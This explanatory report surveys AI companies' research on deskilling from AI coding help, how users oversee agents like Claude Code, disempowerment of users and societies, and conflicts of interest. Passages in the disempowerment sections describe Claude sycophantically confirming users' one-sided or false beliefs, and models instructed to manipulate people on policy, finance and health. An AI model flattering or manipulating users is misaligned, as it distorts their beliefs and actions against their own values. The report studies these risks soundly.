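| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

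The 12 people in the first three rows of the table averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. People may well be able to use AI safely if they ask enough questions, but these scores don't establish that, because participants chose their own approach and stronger programmers may have been more curious. Researchers would have to assign the approaches at random to find out. The best score in the table also comes from just two people.

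The session took about an hour. Participants received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. But Shen and Tamkin expect agents that write and run code by themselves to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because they require even less thought from the user.

Other studies point in the same direction but have similar problems of self-selection. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, over several years. Users whose pattern of practice may indicate reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true among users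 linked to teams at the leading international contests. Those contests ban AI, so people who had let it replace their own practice were probably less likely to qualify.

### How much people let agents do

An AI agent can take actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, its programming agent, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. How closely they watch it therefore matters in practice for human control.

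When Anthropic studied how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, the tool asked for permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

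Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and intervening instead of approving each step. That is plausible, though the figures also fit users paying less attention overall, because people who have stopped approving individual steps can object only by interrupting and so should interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

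The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. More cautious people may have used Claude Code less or stopped using it.

Having users approve every step may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accepted 97% of permission requests and suggests that approval can become a habit, though most requests were probably harmless. Several subscription plans now start in auto mode, in which software decides whether an action can go ahead. Anthropic says auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. The new default also makes the original measurement harder to repeat, because a user who leaves it on hasn't necessarily decided to trust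 Claude.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic points out that the growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the only reason. Users were probably also giving Claude bigger jobs as they came to trust it more.

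Anthropic can see only individual actions by agents that other companies build on Claude. In a sample of 998,481 actions, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is probably too high because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes could be harder to spot.

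Claude Code also gives users some control by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to do this, but doesn't know whether Claude stops at the right moments.

### What Claude users hope for and fear

Classifiers that count what people do rarely show what people think about it. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude asked a fixed list of questions and made up follow-up questions based on the answers. Anthropic had already tested this interviewer on 1,250 professionals. In the larger study, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part in 70 languages.

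People often changed their answers when asked the follow-up questions. For example, people who first said they wanted AI to handle their email later said they wanted more time with their families. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one category and their worries into as many as applied. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work. The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and a loss of human autonomy (22%). Anthropic has also studied loss of autonomy in Claude conversations, where it calls it disempowerment.

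Many answers covered the same topics as the experiments. A third of participants said AI helps people learn, and 17% worried that it makes people think less. Nearly half of those who worried had seen this happen, and teachers were especially likely to report it. People who valued emotional support from AI were about three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. One South Korean user whose friendship was under strain turned to Claude instead of the friend and then lost the friendship, though the conversation might have looked successful in usage data.

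Overall, 67% of participants viewed AI positively. With so many interviews, random error is only about a third of a percentage point, but the sample is still a poor guide to public opinion. It leaves out people who avoid AI and most of those who tried Claude and gave up. Suppose that 40% of the public feel positive about AI, and that these people are three times as likely as everyone else to use Claude and accept the invitation. The share of positive interviews would then be:

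(0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

The 40% is invented, but it shows how a public that is mostly not positive could produce the same result. Interviewing a million volunteers wouldn't fix this. Anthropic also asked people about their hopes first, and then about how AI could develop contrary to them, which may have affected what they complained about. Anthropic acknowledges both problems.

When Anthropic surveyed Americans instead of its own users, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The questions were different, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. But the survey can include people who would never agree to be interviewed by a chatbot.

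### Google DeepMind's work on possible harms

Google DeepMind's best-known work on these subjects is *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a book-length conceptual report on assistants that plan and carry out tasks for a user. In it, Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues argue that such an assistant must balance the interests of the user, the developer and society, and can go wrong by favouring one in a way that harms another. For example, an assistant might harm a lonely user by keeping them talking for the developer's benefit, or harm restaurants and other diners by booking tables at five restaurants for its user and cancelling four of them at the last minute.

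The report also warns that human-like assistants could encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI's trial tested part of this idea by giving some participants an assistant with a more engaging voice, and it found no significant effect. That is some evidence against a large effect within a month, but the report is mostly about assistants that people use for years to manage much of their lives, which no company could have tested in 2024. This kind of work can identify a problem before millions of people have it, but it doesn't show which of the many possible problems are likely.

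In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to markets in which agents trade with each other. They ask whether such a market arises by accident or by design, and how easily its effects spread to the human economy. They expect the current path to lead to an unplanned market with few barriers between the two economies. A crash among agents could then cost people money, and people with better agents could get better deals.

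One of their proposals is to give every user's agent the same budget of virtual currency for auctions of scarce resources. If each agent has 100 credits, one might spend 80 on a morning appointment that its user badly needs and have only 20 left for everything else. Equal budgets would stop rich users from using their money to outbid poor ones, but a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly. An experiment like Anthropic's miniature market could measure how much that advantage matters.

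Google DeepMind has also begun to run large experiments. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people, it used manipulative techniques and changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and countries, so a model that seems safe on health questions in one country could still manipulate people about money in another. How often the model used these techniques didn't reliably predict whether they worked. A classifier that counts manipulative messages in usage data could therefore miss the conversations that do the most harm.

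## Disempowerment of users and of societies

AI researchers use "disempowerment" for two different problems. Situational disempowerment is when one person believes something false, or makes judgements or takes actions that don't fit their own values. Gradual disempowerment would happen to humanity as a whole if AI replaced people in running the economy, culture and states, and people lost influence over them as a result. Either can occur without the other. A man who sends his ex-wife a cruel message that Claude wrote may regret it for years, even though his government still answers to voters. A woman who sees the world clearly might still lose her job, her union and most of her political influence to AI.

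Anthropic has looked for situational disempowerment in real conversations. Gradual disempowerment is still mostly an argument about the future.

### How a chatbot can disempower a user

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could disempower this person in three ways:

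- It could distort their view of reality, for instance by convincing them that the land is degraded scrub when it is a forest with endangered species.
- It could distort their value judgements. They know that the forest matters ecologically, but the conversation presses them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first.
- It could distort their actions. They want to save the forest but are short of time, so they ask the AI to write their public comment, and the comment doesn't express what they think.

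An assistant could also mislead someone into opposing the development. Disempowerment depends on whether the person's beliefs are true and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values, meaning lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. People who rely on GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but they can still understand their situation and act on their values. The programmers who learned less about Trio with an AI assistant weren't disempowered in this sense either. They would be disempowered if they could no longer tell what their own software did and so released something they would otherwise have objected to.

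Deference isn't necessarily disempowering either. Children defer to their parents, and patients usually to their doctors. A doctor controls which medicines a patient can get and much of what the patient knows about the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor uses this power in the patient's interest. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values.

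Mrinank Sharma led the project, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. He and Miles McCain, who helped with the technical work, were at Anthropic, but the paper doesn't name their teams. Several members of the Societal Impacts team, including Deep Ganguli and Esin Durmus, gave comments. The two supervisors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were from outside Anthropic and had co-written the main paper on gradual disempowerment a year earlier. Both were at the University of Toronto, and Douglas was also at the ACS Research Group.

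### How Claude rated the conversations

The researchers used Clio (now Anthropic Insights) to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. It also removed those where the user wanted to cause harm, since Claude shouldn't empower such people. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

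For actions, asking Claude "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly asking it what to do about important decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life as severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic is mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Inventing information also counts as severe, which seems harsh if the invention is trivial, but outright fabrication was rare among the cases the researchers examined.

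Claude also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

Sharma and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels to validate them. Claude Opus 4.5's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't rated "severe".

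The validation therefore gives little assurance about the severe cases, which received most of the attention. For reality distortion, Claude rated about five conversations moderate for every one it rated severe. If it mistakenly rated one in ten truly moderate conversations as severe, more than half of the conversations it rated severe would actually be moderate, and every such mistake would count as agreement in the test.

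The screening step has the opposite effect, because it dropped just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

There is also direct evidence of misclassification. The authority classifier was supposed to find users who submitted to Claude, for example by calling it "Master", but in the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations it flagged, users made Claude call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues accept that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

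### How often it happened

| Distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Severe cases per 100 million conversations | Conversations with signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 76,000 | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | about 48,000 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 17,000 | 0.018% |

The "1 in" figures come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Sharma and colleagues calculated what the rates would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which they consider conservative because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. For reality distortion:

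100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day

By the same method, about 300,000 conversations a day would involve a severely vulnerable user.

The table counts conversations rather than people, so someone who returns ten times a day for reassurance about a conspiracy counts ten times. The rows shouldn't be added together, because one conversation can involve several kinds of distortion. The rates come from Claude, and other chatbots behave differently and have different users.

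False positives could also inflate the estimate. If Claude wrongly rated only one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 50,000 of the 76,000 cases. The calculation shows that a rare problem can affect many people, but 76,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Signs of actual disempowerment had to appear in the conversation itself. Some users said that Claude had opened their eyes to a conspiracy and then ended relationships or prepared public announcements. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later told Claude "it wasn't me". The percentages in the table amount to roughly 720 conversations for reality distortion and 270 for action distortion. These are about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, but only 2% of those with the same level of potential for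 action distortion.

Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. This is probably right for actions but less certain for beliefs, because Claude has to decide which beliefs are false from one person's account of their own life.

The risk varied greatly by subject. According to the paper, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, though a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%. The paper puts the rate at about 5% for health and about 5% for society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average understates the risk in subjects such as relationships and health.

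When Claude distorted reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with the user. The most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. For example, a user describes a quarrel with their partner, and Claude, having heard only one side, confirms that the partner is a narcissist. The user builds on this in the next message, and Claude agrees again. The potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

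### Why the rate seemed to rise

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used the same prompts throughout and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

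That was shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase built up over several months, and a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Conversations on risky subjects also became more common. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rate rose within those subjects as well.

Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. A change in the mix of rated conversations could even have produced a rise by itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the complaints and nothing else changes, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.25% (50 of 800).

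Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Claude distorted reality in this study mainly through sycophantic agreement, so changes in the models probably didn't cause most of the rise. A change in who was using Claude, what they told it or which conversations they rated is a more likely explanation. The data can't show which explanation is right, and repeating the December study on a random sample each year would provide much better evidence.

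### Why users liked these conversations

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values. But they stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because the users didn't know it was false. A company that relied on ratings could therefore notice that people regretted a message but miss that the AI had misled them, for example about their family.

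People choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. A user might have been just as happy with a reply that questioned their story. Some users may want to hand over a decision, which isn't always a mistake.

The researchers then tested whether training could encourage this behaviour. AI companies often use a preference model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer and scores the chatbot's replies during training. The researchers selected 360 artificial prompts that were especially likely to produce disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and checked which replies a preference model scored highest.

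Selecting the reply the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets barely changed how often the selected reply was disempowering. So this preference model neither discouraged disempowerment nor rewarded it as strongly as users' ratings would suggest. The model that judged whether replies were disempowering was inconsistent, which could hide a small effect.

### How societies could lose influence gradually

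Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling and without a sudden leap in AI's abilities. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
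3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose much of both kinds of influence. A strike has no force if the employer can manage without the strikers.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier.
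6. If all the systems drift in this way, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee to show how much of this influence is unintentional. A customer can buy a cup because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and the customer earns money too. Nobody in the chain has to care about the customer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. If most of that 60% went to AI instead, companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

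Some researchers expect competition to push companies to let AI make more decisions, even if their managers have doubts. A company that requires human approval for every investment will be slower than one that doesn't. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave fewer people able to do those jobs and give employers another reason to use AI.

In a milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. GDP growth could hide this for a long time. In absolute disempowerment, people compete with AI for land and energy and can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either outcome.

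Most of the argument depends on the third step, and the main objection is that societies already support many people whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to elderly, disabled and destitute people, and they see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing indefinitely. They weren't replying to Kulveit and colleagues, but their example is a problem for any claim that people lose support once they lose economic value.

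The example of pensioners doesn't fully answer the argument. Pensioners live in countries where the government still needs other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and many of those people have elderly parents. No country has tried to support almost everyone this way. Trammell and Ho also understand why people might want a stronger guarantee than that the wealthy will stay willing to pay.

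Another objection is that people would notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique that has *Gradual Disempowerment* as one of its two main targets, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters could interrupt that progress. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, expects a serious backlash if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), which reprints his introduction. He thinks angry voters might even prevent an AI boom.

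But Hall's two-point threshold is a hypothesis, and a gradual change could stay below it. In Anthropic's substantial scenario for 2030, AI adds less than one point to unemployment, even though labour's share of income falls. Only the extreme scenario would pass the threshold. People would be more likely to resist a sudden change than the gradual one that Kulveit and colleagues worry about.

### Whether one kind leads to the other

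Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection between the two kinds of disempowerment. People will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with fully independent AI agents. Suppose these human-AI teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well than purely human work does. More and more of a society's important work would then express values that nobody really holds.

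The starting point is plausible, since many people already work with AI, and a property manager who does could replace two colleagues who don't. The rest of the connection holds only if three other things are true.

First, users would have to be disempowered at work, and the study gives little evidence of this. The risk was highest in relationships and lifestyle, but only about 1% in business and finance and lower still in software. That difference is partly due to the method, because the researchers screened out purely technical conversations and didn't include business customers. The rates were about 3% for legal and government subjects and 5% for society and culture, so the idea has more support in politics and culture than in the economy.

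The distortions would also have to push people in a similar direction. Suppose a council receives 10,000 comments about the forest, 5,050 against clearing it and 4,950 in favour. If AI misstates 1% of them at random, the errors mostly cancel out. But if 100 opponents use a model with the same bias, and it turns their comments into support, the count becomes 5,050 in favour and 4,950 against. The study measured how often distortion might happen, but not whether it pushed people in the same direction.

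Finally, the efficiency would have to be hard to get without the distortion. If a company can work just as fast with an assistant that helps users express their own views, competition gives it no reason to choose one that distorts them. Users' higher ratings suggest that disempowering chatbots might attract consumers, but they aren't evidence of which companies win contracts.

Even if all this happened, it would be only one route to gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a society could lose influence even without much situational disempowerment. Workers with accurate beliefs and a clear sense of their values still lose bargaining power if their employers don't need them.

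An assistant can also serve its user well while reducing someone else's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an assistant helping one person in a space shared with a bystander. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the settings, depending on the assistant's goal and capability. In the forest example, an agent might file hundreds of accurate, well-argued comments for one resident and crowd out everyone else's. A classifier that checked only that resident's conversation would not detect the effect on the others.

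The connection is a reasonable hypothesis, but Anthropic's rates can't serve as an early warning of gradual disempowerment, because they could fall to zero while people's economic and political influence kept shrinking.

### What Anthropic studies

Anthropic (2026) published the Anthropic Institute's research questions in May as *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*. Several of the questions cover parts of the disempowerment argument, though the word itself doesn't appear. One is how much influence workers have over the changes in their jobs and whether their power can be preserved or transformed. This is close to the third step of that argument, where people lose leverage because employers no longer need their labour.

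Anthropic wants to measure how a society's beliefs, writing style and problem-solving change when much of the population consults the same few models. Such a study could show whether distortions point in the same direction, which *Who's in Charge?* couldn't. Its agenda also includes finding ways to detect a decline in critical thinking as people defer more to AI.

The question on paid work is less related to Kulveit and colleagues' argument than it seems. It is about how people could find other sources of meaning if work became less central to their lives, while their concern is that people would also lose the income and bargaining power that make companies and governments pay attention to them. Somebody with a generous basic income and a satisfying hobby could still have no say in how the economy develops.

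The agenda includes questions about how humans can keep control over AI systems that improve themselves, and whether AI makes surveillance cheaper or more effective. It has no questions about whether governments would keep serving citizens whose taxes and labour they no longer needed, or about how losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics might reinforce each other. Kulveit and colleagues think this reinforcement would make disempowerment hard to stop.

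Anthropic says the institute's work will shape the company's decisions. It also expects the work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose stated mission is to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a promise about future influence, like the Societal Impacts team's promise to feed its findings into Claude.

On situational disempowerment, Anthropic admits that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. It suggests studying users across conversations instead of each conversation separately, and teaching people to notice when they are giving up their own judgement. In its summary of the study, the company doesn't commit to either.

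### What Google DeepMind studies

The wording used by Google DeepMind's economists comes closer to the societal problem. Jacobs and Imas evaluate policies partly on "agency and democratic empowerment", separately from welfare. This is useful because two policies can provide the same income but leave people with very different amounts of influence. A monthly payment depends on a government's continued goodwill, while shares in AI companies could come with votes and would be harder to take away.

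The criterion can help a government choose between policies, such as a payment and a public fund, but it doesn't measure how much influence people have now or how quickly they are losing it. The abstract of the Jacobs and Imas paper states the goals as protecting consumer welfare and democratising the gains from technology, both of which are mostly about who gets the money.

Google DeepMind also advertised for a chief AGI economist to study "the distribution of power and resources" after AGI, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI*. The planned research includes building simulations of whole economies with many individual people and companies. Researchers could use such simulations to test whether losses in one system spread to others.

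The company's safety researchers have deliberately left the problem to others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented the harm. Gradual disempowerment fits this definition well, since it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

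Shah and colleagues put structural risks outside the scope of their paper because each risk often needs its own approach, and a developer can't easily create the new norms or institutions required. They add that their technical work could still help, because regulators can set rules for how AI systems behave only if developers know how to make the systems follow them.

This is a fair division of labour for a technical paper, as long as somebody else, perhaps the DeepMind Institute, takes on the structural risks. But the institute's launch essay names cyberattacks, biological risks and a possible loss of control over self-improving systems (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Its range is growing, since in October it listed an essay on human wellbeing and the value of work alongside the one by Imas and colleagues. However, its essays don't commit the company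 to any research.

Google DeepMind has stronger evidence than its competitors on whether a model can manipulate individual users, because its experiments measured changes in people's beliefs directly, while Anthropic had to infer such changes from transcripts. But the experiments tested what a model can do when told to manipulate, so they do not show how often ordinary conversations mislead people.

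### What OpenAI studies

OpenAI's economists include the distribution of economic power in their programme on life after AGI. Their studies of ChatGPT use and of models' abilities inform the argument about gradual disempowerment. The third step of that argument becomes more likely as AI can do a larger share of tasks, but that increase doesn't show whether workers have lost any influence.

The closest OpenAI has come to studying the disempowerment of individuals is its trial with the MIT Media Lab, which measured emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Dependence is one of the conditions that Sharma and colleagues linked to disempowerment. The trial didn't measure situational disempowerment itself, because someone can depend on a chatbot for comfort and still have accurate beliefs.

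Hall writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published ambitious policy memos, with ideas that include public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and a new tax system. A public wealth fund would address part of the problem by giving citizens a share of capital income as their wages became less important. The fact that OpenAI doesn't use the term therefore doesn't mean that it ignores the risk.

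Hall doubts that such plans can work, because the people affected usually have to force a new social contract on the powerful. If he is right, workers would need to win their share while companies still depend on them. Hall also thinks it is too early for AI companies to design redistribution, since nobody knows how many jobs will disappear. He thinks the companies should build better ways to measure the change.

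### From naming the risk to measuring it

A company can name a risk without measuring it, and can measure it without changing anything. The three companies compare as follows:

| | Names the societal risk | Measures something relevant | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Explicitly in *Who's in Charge?*; related questions in the institute's agenda | Potential disempowerment of users; automation and employment | Reports less sycophancy in newer models; policy proposals |
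| Google DeepMind | As structural risk, and as a question about power after AGI | Manipulation of individuals in experiments | Compares policies for governments; leaves structural risks out of its 2025 technical safety plan |
| OpenAI | As the distribution of economic power | Use of ChatGPT, models' abilities and emotional dependence | Policy proposals |

None of the measurements in the table shows whether a society is losing influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, find the points beyond which the loss becomes critical, and test possible remedies. The paper adds that even for military AI, researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. It suggests following the same systems over time to detect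 a loss before the worst effects appear.

Governments already have useful data on the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. If both shares fell for years while GDP grew, the economy and the state would be becoming less dependent on people. Researchers should track labour's share of income as well as the total amount workers earn, because only the share falls in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

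AI companies and their customers have data on decisions, so they could report how many loans, job applications or purchases AI decides without human review, and how these numbers change from year to year. Anthropic's estimate of how often people are involved in agents' actions is a first attempt.

Counting approvals doesn't show whether people are exercising judgement, because a person can approve everything without thinking. Suppose AI recommends decisions on 1,000 planning applications and officials reject only 10. The AI may be very good, or the officials may have stopped reading. The council could find out by secretly adding 50 recommendations with obvious errors, such as one that describes a forest as scrub. Catching 45 of them would show that officials were still exercising judgement, while catching only 5 would show that their approval had become a formality.

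To study effects on culture, researchers could survey the same people about their beliefs every year and compare heavy users of one model with similar people who don't use it. If the heavy users' opinions became more alike and moved towards the model's usual answers, this would be evidence of the shared influence the Anthropic Institute wants to study. AI companies would need to provide the usage records, with users' consent, and somebody else would have to survey the non-users.

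A measurement is more useful if people have agreed beforehand how to respond to it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends monitoring the job market in real time and preparing emergency spending that can start when job losses pass a set threshold. The proposal comes from 26 crisis games with former officials, business leaders and researchers, so it reflects informed opinion, but the games didn't test the policy. A threshold for job losses would also miss people who lose influence over decisions while keeping their jobs.

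Players in the games repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become as powerful as governments and resist oversight. RAND therefore recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI systems themselves instead of relying on the companies' reports.

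## Conflicts of interest and how they can shape findings

A researcher has a conflict of interest when they or their employer gain or lose from what the research finds, whether or not the researcher is honest. For example, a property manager who inspects a building she manages for damp has a conflict of interest even if she reports every wet patch. She could also mislead the owner without lying, by inspecting after a dry month, when there is less damp to find.

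Researchers usually disclose their conflicts of interest. In *Transformative AI*, a set of slides for a Bank of England lecture, Korinek (2026) lists his posts at the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute and states that the views are his own. The audience then knows where to be careful, but he still has the conflict.

### How a conflict can act without false results

Every study involves choices that reasonable people could make differently. If five choices have two defensible options each, there are 32 possible versions of the study. A researcher could pick one that suits the employer without falsifying anything, or even noticing that it does.

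A conflict of interest can first affect which questions researchers choose to study. Jacobs and Imas at Google DeepMind compared twenty-four labour, welfare and tax policies for an economy with advanced AI. Their list seems to leave out limits on how fast companies can release AI that replaces workers, and such limits could cost Google a lot. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* does mention the pace of AI's rollout as something governments may need to consider. But economists have decades of evidence about taxes and benefits and very little about slowing down a technology, so Jacobs and Imas also had a good scientific reason for their choice.

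Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 leave out any catastrophe caused by AI. Gizmodo mocked this because, the night before the release, other Anthropic staff had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The omission is reasonable because a model of wages and GDP would not be useful for studying human extinction.

A choice of measure can also favour the company. At the Harvard forum in September 2026, the economist Jason Furman asked Peter McCrory how he would classify an AI model that took over the job of Furman's research assistant. According to The Harvard Crimson, McCrory called it both augmentation and displacement, because Furman would get more done while the assistant lost the work. As with the three property managers, the Anthropic Economic Index would record only the effect on Furman. That suits a company whose customers are people like Furman, but Anthropic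 has no data on the assistant, who takes no part in Furman's conversation with the model.

OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could show that one version of ChatGPT had worse effects than another, but not that using ChatGPT was worse than using no chatbot. The design had a practical justification, because it is hard to keep people away from chatbots for a month. Shen and Tamkin couldn't fully prevent chatbot use even in their short coding pilots.

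Companies also choose what to emphasise. OpenAI, for example, cited the Stanford evidence on young workers only in a footnote to its 2025 proposals on jobs. The result was new at the time and called for caution, but that hardly justified leaving it out of the main text.

Journalists can change the emphasis again. Korinek and his co-authors gave their three scenarios no probabilities, but The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) begins with the extreme one. It also reports that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed, but the figure in that scenario is 17.9%. It is lower because the number of white-collar jobs falls by about a fifth, but some of the people who lose them find other work. Anthropic didn't write the article, though any company that publishes an extreme scenario can expect headlines about it. But leaving the scenario out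 would have hidden how uncertain the economists were.

Finally, a company chooses when to publish. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale. Its economists released the scenarios on 9 September, and the shares began trading on 19 November. A paper in which AI could raise GDP by a third is good publicity before a share sale, but the dates alone don't show that the sale affected the timing. According to Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, the paper uses a survey from August, so it could hardly have come out much earlier.

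### Why alarming findings can also help a company

Conflicts of interest at AI companies are harder to correct for because the companies don't always want reassuring results. Drug companies want their drugs to look safe and effective, but an AI company may gain if people believe its product can replace half of an office's staff, because some customers and investors want a product that can do that.

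Albergotti reports that critics have accused Anthropic of using safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) similarly suggests that technology companies that blame AI for layoffs may be reversing earlier overhiring and giving investors the explanation most likely to please them.

Alarming results can also support a policy agenda. Anthropic has proposed government measures that become stronger as job losses grow, and it cites its own Economic Index in the proposal. The company produces some of the evidence for the policies it recommends, so readers have reason to check whether those policies would still make sense if other researchers' figures were right.

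Reassuring results benefit AI companies because they give governments less reason to tax or restrict AI. Anthropic told investors that AI-specific taxes were a risk to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Alarming claims have already caused political trouble, as Dario Amodei's predictions of job losses upset the Trump administration. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, responded to those predictions by saying that his company had "seen no evidence" of businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale. He was criticising a competitor and defending his own product, though his claim could still be correct.

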